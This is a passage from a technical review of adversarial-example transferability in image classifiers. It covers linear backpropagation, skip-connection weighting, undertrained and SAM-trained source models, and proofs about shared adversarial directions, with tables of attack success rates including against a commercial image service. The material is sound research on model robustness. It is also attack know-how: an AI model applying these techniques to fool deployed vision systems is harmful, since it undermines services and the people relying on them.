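∇ₓJ = W₁M₁W₂M₂ … M_{d−1}W_d · (∂J/∂output).

Each M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU in a layer and a 0 for each inactive one. The zeros block every path through an inactive unit. Linear backpropagation leaves the forward pass unchanged but omits some of the M matrices from the backward pass, so the blocked paths also contribute to the gradient. Guo and colleagues omitted them for the last two blocks of VGG-19, the same blocks from which they had removed the ReLUs.

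The result is no longer the true gradient of the loss. A small example shows how it can still be a better guide. Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, and two networks that make an error once their score passes 2:

source score = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(3x₂ − 3.1)

target score = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(3x₂ − 2.9).

The networks differ only in the threshold of the second unit. At this image that unit is just inactive in the source, where its input is −0.1, and just active in the target, where its input is 0.1. The source's true gradient is (1, 0), because a tiny change to x₂ has no effect. Linear backpropagation ignores the inactive state and gives (1, 3), which is also the target's true gradient. A step with a Euclidean length of 0.5 has these effects:

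| Direction followed | Alignment with the target's gradient | Source's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step | – | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| True gradient, (1, 0) | 0.32 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Linear backpropagation, (1, 3) | 1.00 | 2.48 | 2.68 |

Only the linear direction fools either network. The ordinary attack would still fail if it took many small steps, because the true gradient would be (1, 0) at each one. But linear backpropagation helps here only because the second unit was close to switching on. If that unit's input were 3x₂ − 9 in both networks, it would stay inactive, and the linear direction would raise the score to 1.16, compared with 1.50 for the true gradient.

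On the real networks, the linear backward pass raised iterative transfer to the wide ResNet from 64.3% to 91.6%. Without fine-tuning or loss of accuracy, it matched the modified network's best result. Results for the other targets, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet, were within a few points of these. Transfer also improved when the source was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, or a ResNet-50 or Inception v3 on ImageNet.

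### The same region, a better search

A network's adversarial region depends only on its predictions for altered images. Changing the backward pass does not affect those predictions, so the source's adversarial region keeps the same width, number of adversarial directions and overlap with the wide ResNet's region. Yet transfer rose by 27 points, more than most of the differences between deep and shallow sources on ImageNet. The improvement must come from a better search direction within the same region.

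The ordinary iterative attack fooled the source, VGG-19, on 99.96% of images and the linear one on all of them, so the higher transfer rate also does not come from fooling the source more often. The linear backward pass found different adversarial examples, which were much more likely to fool the target as well. Averaging over noisy copies also leaves the source network unchanged, which suggests that it too improves transfer by finding different examples.

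This weakens the proposed explanation of the depth effect without refuting it. Transfer is possible only if the adversarial regions of the source and target overlap, and a wider overlap may well make it easier. But a low transfer rate is not evidence of a narrow region, because a poor search direction can also cause it. If depth makes the gradient a worse search direction, examples from deep sources will transfer badly even if those sources have adversarial regions as wide as those of shallow ones.

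Tests on the source itself confirm that the ordinary gradient can be a poor guide. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, attacked four CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary and linear backpropagation, using the same number and size of steps. With five steps, the success rates in per cent were:

| Network attacked | Ordinary | Linear |
|---|---|---|
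| VGG-16 | 71.4 | 97.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 90.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 58.3 | 82.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.9 | 99.9 |

With 500 steps, both methods succeeded on every image. The ordinary gradient could also find adversarial examples, but it took more steps.

Li and colleagues also proved a version of this for a two-layer ReLU network with random Gaussian weights. They assume that a best adversarial example x* exists and that the attack minimises the squared difference between the network's outputs at x and at x*. Up to a constant factor, the average gradient under linear backpropagation is

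x − x*,

so a step against it leads straight towards x*. The ordinary gradient has an additional term that depends on the angle between x and x*, and this term generally bends the path. For small enough steps, the linear attack is on average at least as close to x* at every stage. Its gradients are also longer, but in simulations it kept its advantage after Li and colleagues rescaled both gradients to the same length. The theorem says nothing about a second network, and real networks do not have random weights, so it explains faster attacks on the source better than it explains transfer.

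*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives a different theoretical account, based on interactions, or how much the effect of changing one pixel depends on changes to others. For a simplified attack without the sign function or the size limit, the paper proves that linear backpropagation produces perturbations with smaller interactions than the ordinary multi-step attack does. Such perturbations rely less on a precise combination of changes, which may be why they work on other networks.

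### Whether the backward pass has to be linear

Guo and colleagues presented their results as partial support for the linearity hypothesis. Zhang, Benz and colleagues disagreed in *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero, so a tiny change to an image can switch a whole set of paths on or off. Replacing that derivative with a constant makes the backward pass linear, but it also removes the jump. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the improvement in transfer came from removing the jump rather than from linearity.

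They therefore replaced the ReLU's derivative with a smooth curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1:

derivative at z = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βz)), with β = 0.5.

The forward pass again stayed the same. They applied either this smooth rule or the linear one to an increasing number of ReLUs in a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, starting from the later layers. The average transfer rates over six targets, in per cent, were:

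| ReLUs changed in the backward pass | Linear rule | Smooth rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| 7 | 43.0 | 45.8 |
| 11 | 24.7 | 46.1 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 54.6 |

The linear rule was better when it replaced only a few derivatives. When it replaced 15, the transfer rate fell to less than half the ordinary rate, and the attack fooled the source model only 66% of the time. The smooth rule gave its best result with 15 replacements. The success rates on individual targets are all whole percentages, which suggests that the test used only about a hundred images. Differences of a few percentage points are therefore unreliable, but a difference of 37 points is too large to be explained by sampling error.

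These results show that a more linear backward pass does not always improve transfer. Linearity may still matter, because the smooth rule is a compromise between the ReLU and a linear unit. The curve approaches the ReLU's abrupt step as β grows and flattens into a constant as β approaches zero, which is the linear rule apart from a scaling factor. At β = 0.5, a unit with an input of −2 still passes back 27% of its gradient. The advantage could therefore come from smoothness, from partial linearity, or from letting some of the gradient through inactive units.

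Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, favour the idea that blocked gradients limit transfer. In a ResNet-50, they set randomly chosen entries of the gradient to zero partway through the backward pass, and the more entries they deleted, the worse the examples transferred. When they replaced randomly chosen zeros in the ReLU derivatives with ones, transfer rose with the share replaced. For max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch, transfer was best when they replaced about 30% of the zeros rather than all of them.

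They then combined a smooth derivative for the ReLUs with a rule that shares the gradient among all the values in a pooling patch. With an iterative attack on ResNet-50, transfer to a DenseNet rose from 36.9% to 70.7%, compared with 59.3% for linear backpropagation. Transfer to an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet rose only from 5.5% to 12.4%.

Their experiments also suggest that smoothing and linear backpropagation correct much the same fault. VMI-FGSM, one of the attacks they tested, already smooths its gradient using information about how the gradient varies. Adding linear backpropagation to it raised transfer to Inception v3 by only 5 points, from 42.7% to 47.7%, compared with 11 points for the basic iterative attack. It gave no gain against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet.

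### Gradients through skip connections

Skip connections offer another way to change the backward pass without changing the network. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, started from the output of a residual block with input z, which is z + f(z). Its derivative is 1 + f′, so the gradient through several blocks contains the product

(1 + f₁′)(1 + f₂′) … (1 + f_L′).

The 1 in each bracket comes from the skip connection, and f′ is the gradient through the block's layers. In a first test on a ResNet-18, they made examples with gradients that bypassed the layers of the last two blocks. Transfer to VGG-19 rose from 52.5% to 62.1%. Their full method changes every bracket to 1 + γf′, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, transfer from ResNet-152 to VGG-19 rose from 45.0% to 79.9%.

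Multiplying out the brackets turns the gradient into a sum over paths, where a path through the layers of k blocks has its weight multiplied by γᵏ. Long paths therefore lose the most weight. A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, and if f′ counted as much as the skip connection in each of them, the average path would pass through the layers of eight blocks. With γ = 0.5, the weighted average falls to 5.3, and with γ = 0.2 it falls to 2.7. The attack then mostly uses the gradients of shorter paths, although the network's depth is unchanged.

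Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to low-level features, such as edges and textures, which different networks are more likely to share, but they did not test this separately. In DenseNets, transfer fell again when γ was too small, which suggests that the longer paths also carry useful information. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), an extended study of the same method, again concludes that gradients from skip connections carry more transferable information.

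The 2020 experiments also complicate the claim that deeper sources are worse. These are the transfer rates to Inception v3 for an ordinary ten-step attack and for the same attack with γ = 0.5, in per cent:

| Source | Ordinary gradient | More gradient from skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4 | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0 | 38.4 |
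| ResNet-152 | 26.6 | 44.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7 | 57.4 |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9 | 60.5 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0 | 65.5 |

With the ordinary gradient, depth made little difference among the ResNets, and the deepest network in each family was the best source. Against VGG-19, however, the ordinary attacks transferred much worse from deeper ResNets. Wu, Wang and colleagues suspect that attacks transfer better between networks of similar depth because their architectures are more alike. Wu and Zhu's digit networks didn't show this pattern, but they all had the same simple design.

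Depth also made the one-step attack less effective on the source model itself. The attack's success rate fell from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 and from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201. Reducing the gradient from the blocks' layers raised the success rate. This is evidence that comparisons using one-step attacks are biased against deep source models.

The weighting of skip connections also matters for linear backpropagation. Removing the ReLU derivatives from a residual block enlarges the gradient through its layers, which then outweighs the gradient through the skip connection. Guo and colleagues corrected this by scaling the gradient through the layers back to its usual size. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, with each pixel changing by up to 5% of its range, the ordinary attack transferred 38.2% of the time. Linear backpropagation reached 45.8% without the correction and 73.4% with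 it, so most of its advantage in residual networks depended on the correction. The smooth rule depended on the correction much less, with rates of 75.2% without it and 82.4% with it.

Guo and colleagues also combined linear backpropagation with extra weight on the skip connections. For ResNet-50 at the same size limit, their average transfer rates were 38.6% with the ordinary gradient, 52.1% with the skip-connection method, 75.5% with linear backpropagation and 78.9% with both. The skip-connection method added 13.5 percentage points by itself but only 3.4 on top of linear backpropagation, so the two methods probably correct some of the same problems.

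### Limits of the better direction

Guo and colleagues found that linear backpropagation improved the transfer of untargeted attacks but made targeted attacks much less successful on the source network. In targeted attacks on Inception v3, with pixel changes of up to 16 grey levels, the ordinary attack reached the chosen wrong label on the source for 99.98% of images, while linear backpropagation did so for only 4.3%. In untargeted attacks at the same limit, linear backpropagation raised the average transfer rate from 44.1% to 87.3%. The modified gradient evidently led away from the correct label in a way that also worked on other networks, but lost the information needed to reach a particular wrong label.

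More recent work mostly supports changes to the backward pass. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues concludes that adjusting how gradients pass back through the source model consistently improves transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) argues that such methods miss further gains by neglecting the forward pass. But changing the forward pass alters the function that the attack works on, so any gain could come from a different adversarial region as well as from a better search.

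## Changing the training while the depth stays fixed

Depth alone does not determine how well a source network's adversarial examples transfer. Changing only the training can move the transfer rate by tens of percentage points, more than most of the gaps between shallow and deep networks on ImageNet. Depth may still have an effect of its own, but experiments at a fixed depth can show which properties of a trained network are associated with good transfer.

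### Undertrained sources

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained source networks for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved a copy after each epoch. They called the copy with the lowest loss on held-out images "fully trained" and earlier copies with a higher loss "undertrained". The fully trained copy always came from the last ten or so epochs. The targets were separately trained networks of five designs.

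For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with each pixel changing by up to 5% of its range, a 20-step iterative attack gave these error rates on the targets, in per cent:

| Target | Fully trained source | Best undertrained source |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.6 | 97.8 |
| SENet-18 | 75.6 | 97.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.6 | 97.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 64.6 | 94.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.4 | 97.9 |

The targets misclassify about 5% of the images without any attack. Choosing the best epoch after seeing the results makes the undertrained source look better than it should, but probably not by much, since the same epoch was best for every target.

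An undertrained source can work well on targets at other stages of training. Miller and Vosoughi took two ResNet-18s and tested every third epoch of one against every third epoch of the other. Copies of the source from epochs 20 to 40 worked best against almost every stage of the target.

Their ImageNet results also allow a comparison between a shallow source and a deep one. These are the error rates on two targets from other families, in per cent, under an iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next:

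| Source | MobileNetV2, full training | MobileNetV2, undertraining | GoogLeNet, full training | GoogLeNet, undertraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 75.9 | 81.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.7 | 88.8 | 69.3 | 81.8 |

After full training, the 18-layer network was the better source by about six points. With undertraining, the difference disappeared. The deep network's disadvantage against these targets therefore came from late training, not from its design. ResNet-18 kept a lead of almost four points against SENet-18, but SENet-18 is itself a modified ResNet-18. The comparison also uses only one training run for each network, and the two designs differ in more than depth.

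Undertraining brought no clear benefit when MobileNetV2 was the source on ImageNet. It also did not help when adversarial training had made both networks resistant to iterative attacks.

Miller and Vosoughi examined two possible causes, gradient alignment and the curvature of the source's loss around the test images. Alignment rose sharply and transfer improved after epoch 30, when they reduced the size of the training steps. For many pairs, however, alignment then stayed high while transfer got worse. Curvature fits this later decline better. In four of the five designs, it was lowest at the best epoch for transfer and had risen again by the end of training. The exception was MobileNetV2, the design that undertraining helped least.

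ResNet-18 had the lowest curvature of the five designs at every epoch and was the best source overall. SENet-18 has the same nominal depth but higher curvature, so depth does not account for the difference between them. The momentum results also support an explanation based on curvature. Momentum helps an attack escape small local peaks in the source's loss, and its advantage over the plain iterative attack grew with curvature (average correlation 0.86).

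### Early stopping and flat minima

A common explanation for the benefit of early stopping is that networks learn robust features first and later come to rely on brittle features that other networks are less likely to share. Robust features are patterns in the data that still predict the label after small adversarial changes.

*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) tested this explanation with two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on each and used it to attack ten ordinary targets. If the explanation were right, the network that could learn only non-robust features should have become a better source as it learned them. Instead, transfer from both networks peaked and then declined at about the same epochs. An ordinary source also transferred best at the same epoch whether the targets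 were trained on robust or non-robust features.

The timing of the peak in transfer depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. For each of the ten targets, the best source came from epochs 51 to 55. When they instead reduced the rate only once, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with the reduction, although it was smaller at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without a peak.

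Each reduction also caused an abrupt fall in sharpness, which measures how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly:

sharpness = max L(w + e) − L(w), over all changes e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ.

Here w stands for the weights, L for the average loss on the training data, and ρ for the largest change considered. Suppose the loss near a minimum is 50u², where u is the distance from it. With ρ = 0.1, the sharpness is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the loss is 0.5u² instead, the sharpness is 0.005, so the minimum is flatter. After falling, sharpness slowly rose again as training continued, and transfer declined.

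That suggested training the source to avoid sharp minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does so by computing two gradients at each training step. It moves the weights uphill by a distance ρ, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights:

e = ρ · ∇L(w) ÷ ‖∇L(w)‖, and then w ← w − α · ∇L(w + e),

where α is the learning rate. In a narrow valley the gradient at the displaced point is steep, which makes it hard for the weights to settle. A cheaper method averages the weights from the last quarter of ordinary training, which tends to give a point nearer the middle of a valley.

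With a ResNet-50 source and a limit of 4/255 per pixel, the average success rates over ten targets were as follows, in per cent:

| Training of the source | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, complete | 56.1 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 70.2 | 20.0 |
| Averaged weights | 60.3 | 20.8 |
| SAM with a large ρ | 85.5 | 48.8 |
| Adversarial training with tiny perturbations | 62.5 | 49.7 |

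The large ρ was 0.3, six times the value in the original work on SAM. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, SAM with this ρ improved transfer but lowered accuracy from 69.8% with ordinary training to 67.9%, so better accuracy does not explain the gain.

Stronger weight decay reduced transfer, the opposite of SAM's effect. The ResNet-50 source transferred best with the weight decay used to train the targets. Demontis and colleagues had found that strongly regularised sources transferred better on average, but their weakly regularised neural networks had no weight decay. Adding some weight decay may help even if raising it from a normal amount to a large one reduces transfer. Both the kind and the amount of regularisation matter, so "weak regularisation" is an unreliable measure of complexity for predicting transfer.

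### Flat in the weights, smooth in the input

Sharpness describes how the loss changes when the weights change and the image stays fixed. Adversarial examples change the image instead, so a flat minimum need not make the loss smooth with respect to the image.

Two networks can compute the same function of the input and still differ tenfold in their sensitivity to changes in the weights. For example, a network with one input and two weights, f(x) = a · b · x, computes f(x) = x both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. The output and the input gradient are the same everywhere under both settings, so any attack would find the same adversarial examples. But raising b by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1x when a = 1 and by x when a = 10.

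There is nevertheless a mathematical connection. The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input by δ changes the result by Wδ, and so does leaving the input alone and adding

E = (Wδ)xᵀ ÷ ‖x‖²

to the weights, because Ex = Wδ. If the loss at one image withstands every small change to the weights, it must also withstand the corresponding small changes to the image. Sharpness, however, concerns the average loss over the whole training set. A change to the weights could raise the loss on some images and lower it on others, leaving the average almost unchanged, while an attack can choose a separate perturbation for each image.

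Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found this gap in a published robustness guarantee based on the flatness of a network's last layer. The guarantee left out the first-order change in the loss on the grounds that the gradient is zero at a minimum, but only the average gradient has to be zero. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples all have the input value 1, two with one label and the third with another. The best model gives the majority label a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients cancel although none is zero. Moving the input of a majority example to 0.99 raises its loss by more than 210 times what the guarantee allows.

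The omitted first-order term also matters in real networks. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Opazo changed the last layer's input by 0.1% of its length in the most damaging direction. The first-order term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term that the guarantee kept. Adding the same vector to the last layer's weights for every class could also make the flatness estimate a hundred times larger with practically no effect on the outputs. That estimate is only a convenient upper bound on flatness, and the exact measure does not change. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) also warns that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to correlate with robustness, and instead measures the flatness of the loss on adversarial examples.

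The most direct evidence on how the two properties are connected comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*. They measured smoothness in the input by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the surface bends most, and averaged it over images. They then trained sources with different penalties. Two penalised the input gradient, either of the loss or of the network's outputs. The other two acted on the weights, by penalising the weight gradient or by using SAM.

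All four generally made the loss smoother in the input, but those that acted on the weights did so much less and less consistently. Flatter weights therefore do bring some input smoothness, though not much. If input smoothness were all that counted, SAM should have been a worse choice than either input penalty. These are the transfer rates averaged over four targets, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet) with a limit of 8/255:

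| Training of the source | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 27.1 |
| Penalty on the loss's input gradient | 59.5 | 67.9 |
| Penalty on the outputs' input gradient | 74.2 | 69.8 |
| SAM | 75.9 | 52.1 |
| SAM and penalty on the outputs' input gradient | 81.0 | 77.3 |

SAM was the best single method on CIFAR-10, although its networks were less smooth than those trained with the input penalties. On ImageNette it was worse than both input penalties.

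Gradient alignment is a possible explanation. The average cosine between the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was 0.141. Training the ResNet-18 with SAM raised this to 0.196, while penalising the loss's input gradient left it almost unchanged at 0.139. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network trained with SAM behaves like an average of many networks, and so depends less on the quirks of one set of weights. They describe this as speculation, but it fits the earlier finding that attacks on several sets of weights transfer better than attacks on one.

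Flatness in weight space and flatness in input space also seem to improve transfer separately. Gubri and colleagues combined SAM with RAP, an attack that looks for adversarial examples in flat regions of the source's input loss. On ImageNet, the success rate rose from 17.8% to 26.2% with RAP alone, to 48.8% with SAM alone and to 56.2% with both. The combined gain of 38.4 points is close to the sum of the separate gains, 39.4 points. If SAM worked mainly by making the input loss flatter, the gains should have overlapped more.

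### Light and heavy adversarial training

Adversarial training can make a network a better or worse source, depending on the size of the perturbations used in training, which Zhang and colleagues call the budget. They varied the budget while keeping the architecture fixed, and trained three networks with different seeds at each setting. As the budget grew, transfer improved at first and then declined.

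One of their tests used a commercial image service run by Alibaba as the target. These are the success rates of untargeted examples from ImageNette sources, in per cent:

| Training of the source | Attack limit 8/255 | Attack limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 52.2 |
| Adversarial, budget 1 | 35.0 | 82.6 |
| Adversarial, budget 5 | 15.6 | 60.0 |

Light training was much better than heavy training at both limits. Heavy training was worse than ordinary training only at the smaller limit.

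Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment. Small budgets made the loss much smoother and reduced alignment only slightly. With larger budgets, the networks were already so smooth that further gains in smoothness were small, but alignment kept falling.

Their argument for why adversarial training smooths the loss starts from what it penalises, the largest rise in loss within the budget ε. To second order, this rise is at most

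ε · ‖g‖ + ½ · σ · ε²,

where g is the input gradient and σ is the largest curvature. Zhang and colleagues assume that each training image sits at a local minimum of the loss, which makes g zero and leaves only the curvature term. That assumption is doubtful, since gradient attacks work precisely because g is usually not zero. The conclusion can survive without it. Training that lowers the whole expression puts pressure on both gradient size and curvature, and the share of the pressure that falls on curvature grows with the budget.

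They attribute the loss of alignment to the training data. Adversarial examples differ from natural images, so a source model trained on them learns from a different distribution than an ordinary target does. To test this idea more generally, they trained sources with four common ways of altering the data, including CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another and mixes their labels, and label smoothing, which replaces a fully certain label with a less certain one. Alignment fell in most cases, most of all when the labels changed. With CutMix, the cosine between the ResNet-18 and the ordinary VGG-16 dropped from 0.141 to 0.036. At its strongest setting, CutMix reduced the average transfer rate on CIFAR-10 from 55.2% to 13.1%.

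Label smoothing gives the clearest evidence that a smooth loss is not enough for good transfer. It made the source model smoother on both data sets, but the cosine fell to 0.047, and the average transfer rate on CIFAR-10 fell to about 33% at the strongest setting. These tests show that altered training data can damage alignment, but they do not establish that heavy adversarial training does its damage this way.

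Across all the training methods, smoothness and alignment together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer, depending on the data set, target and attack limit. The source's accuracy and the attack's success on the source correlated only weakly with transfer, but the networks differed little on either measure.

As the attack grew larger, transfer correlated less with alignment and more with smoothness. For a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, the correlation with alignment fell from 0.91 at a limit of 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.54 to 0.75. Alignment at the unaltered image predicts transfer less well for larger perturbations unless the loss is smooth. This may be why the heavily trained source, which was smooth but poorly aligned, did relatively better on Alibaba's service at the larger limit.

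### When the targets are adversarially trained too

*Defense That Attacks* tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks in both roles on ImageNet. The targets' average accuracy on unaltered images and after the attacks was as follows, in per cent, so lower figures mean better transfer:

| Source of the examples | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3 | 64.3 |
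| Ordinary sources | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained sources | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Accuracy was 32.9% when both networks were ordinary and 13.2% when both were adversarially trained, but this comparison changes the source and the target together. Switching only the source from ordinary to adversarially trained lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on ordinary targets and by 34.9 points on adversarially trained targets. Most of the advantage of adversarially trained sources therefore depends on the target having been trained the same way.

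The source models had been trained on perturbations of at most 2 grey levels, whereas the attack could change each pixel by up to 16. The reasoning of Zhang and colleagues implies that such light training and a large attack limit favour a smooth source. Similarity between source and target could still matter more than smoothness. An ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while its adversarially trained version reduced it only to 12.0%. When EfficientNet-B0 was used to attack the larger EfficientNet-B7, the ordinary version reduced accuracy to 14.4% and the adversarially trained version to 22.9%.

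This experiment cannot show whether depth or capacity affects transfer after adversarial training, because all the sources were small members of their families (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and all the targets were larger networks. Testing capacity would require large sources as well.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found a different pattern with networks that their makers had defended against attack, mostly ones from a public ranking of robust models. These are the average error rates over nine attacks, in per cent, with the defended source being the one of median robustness:

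| Data and targets | No attack | Undefended sources | Defended source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

Both studies found that defended sources work better against defended targets. They disagree about ordinary ImageNet targets, against which the defended source here did much worse than the undefended ones. The trade-off between smoothness and alignment could explain the disagreement. The attack limit on ImageNet was only 4/255, and networks in such a ranking have usually had heavier adversarial training. But the studies also used different architectures and attacks, so this explanation remains untested.

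The same study found no clear link between robustness and transfer among its 68 defended CIFAR-10 models. Both the sources and the targets were defended, so this result does not cover the change from ordinary to light adversarial training. A correlation coefficient can also be close to zero when transfer rises with robustness and then falls, which is the pattern that Zhang and colleagues observed.

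One of the nine attacks, LGV, briefly trains the source network further at a high learning rate, without changing its depth, and makes adversarial examples from the sets of weights collected along the way. With the median defended source on CIFAR-10, LGV raised the error rate of undefended targets to 91.9%, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 30%. The researchers suspect that the extra training undid the effects of the adversarial training. Consistent with this, LGV was much less effective against defended targets, where it produced an error rate of 18.7%, compared with 29.5% for the best attack.

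## Proofs about linear and two-layer classifiers

Experiments rarely isolate one cause of transfer because trained networks differ in so many ways, but researchers can prove results about simpler models. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that certain directions fool every classifier of a given type that fits the same data. They also concluded that perturbations made for more complex models are more likely to transfer, whereas Wu and Zhu found that examples from deeper networks transferred less often.

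The proofs define an adversarial direction more loosely than the experiments do. In the proofs, a direction is adversarial at a correctly classified input if moving some distance along it, however large, makes the classifier wrong.

### A direction shared by all linear classifiers

Suppose each training point xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. A linear classifier answers with the sign of w·x + b, where w has length 1. If it labels every training point correctly, it separates the data, and its margin γ is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point. Let w* be the weights of the separating classifier with the largest margin, γ*. By a standard result about SVMs,

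w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

Now take any other separating classifier. Every training point lies at least γ on the correct side of its boundary, so yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ. Multiplying by αᵢ and adding up gives

w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ − b Σ αᵢyᵢ = γ Σ αᵢ.

Because the right-hand side is positive, moving a point labelled −1 along w* raises the score of every separating classifier at a steady rate until its predicted label changes. For points labelled +1, the opposite direction works.

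The same calculation with w* in place of w gives Σ αᵢ = 1/γ*, so the inequality also sets a minimum for gradient alignment:

cos θ ≥ γ/γ*,

where θ is the angle between w and w*. A classifier with close to the largest possible margin must have nearly the same gradient direction as w*. One with a small margin need not.

A small example shows how much this matters. The points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) have the label +1, and (0, −1) has the label −1. The maximum-margin classifier has w* = (0, 1), b = 0 and a margin of 1. Two other classifiers, A with w = (0.8, 0.6) and B with w = (−0.8, 0.6), also separate the data if b = 0.4, each with a margin of 0.2. Both give the point (0, −1) a score of −0.2, and a step of length 0.5 from there has these effects:

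| Direction of the step | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| A's gradient, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.30 | −0.34 |
| B's gradient, (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.34 | 0.30 |
| Maximum-margin direction, (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A positive score is an error. A gradient attack on either classifier makes the other more confident in the correct answer, even though both are exactly linear and fit the same data perfectly. The shared direction exists, but neither classifier's gradient points along it.

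The proof also shows that any step longer than γ* along the shared direction is enough to make a classifier misclassify the training point nearest its boundary. Charles and colleagues extend this result to all training points, but that does not follow. In the example, γ* is 1, but B classifies (−1, 1) correctly until the point has moved by 3.

They also consider two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of n points each. The weights have length at most B, the inputs have length at most R, and each classifier labels all but a share ρ of its own sample correctly, with a score of at least 1 in size. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction is adversarial for both classifiers on at least

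(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points of each sample. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, that is 5,786 points. With BR = 50 the number is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. Small weights, which strong regularisation encourages, therefore give a better guarantee as long as the classifiers still fit their data. But the shared direction comes from the points that both classifiers label correctly, so someone with access only to the source cannot compute it.

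### Two-layer networks with non-negative output weights

The second main theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs whose outputs are summed with non-negative weights. The network outputs +1 if this sum exceeds a positive threshold and −1 otherwise. For any data set, a single direction is adversarial for every such network that fits the data, at every point the network correctly labels −1.

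The restriction on the output weights makes the region labelled −1 convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each ReLU unit is a convex function of the input, so a sum of these units with non-negative weights is also convex. The inputs at which a convex function is below a threshold form a convex region.

The direction is v = x₊ − x₋, where x₊ is any training point labelled +1 and x₋ is any training point labelled −1. A convex region is an intersection of half-spaces, and x₊ lies outside or on the edge of at least one half-space that contains x₋. Moving along v therefore brings every point in the region closer to that edge at the same rate, so every point eventually leaves. The published proof claims that moving along v brings points closer to the edge of every half-space, which is false in general, but the proof only requires one such half-space.

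The theorem does not cover points that the network labels +1, and it does not guarantee that the perturbation is small. A full step along v from x₋ leads to x₊, a genuine example of the other class. If x₋ is a picture of a three and x₊ a picture of a seven, the "adversarial" step may simply change the three into a seven.

### What the asymmetry compares

The direction v also works on every linear classifier that separates the data, because

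w·v = (w·x₊ + b) − (w·x₋ + b) > 0.

The reverse can fail, in that w* need not be adversarial for a two-layer network. Using the same three points, written as (p, q), consider a network that answers +1 when

ReLU(p − 0.5) + ReLU(−p − 0.5) > 0.25.

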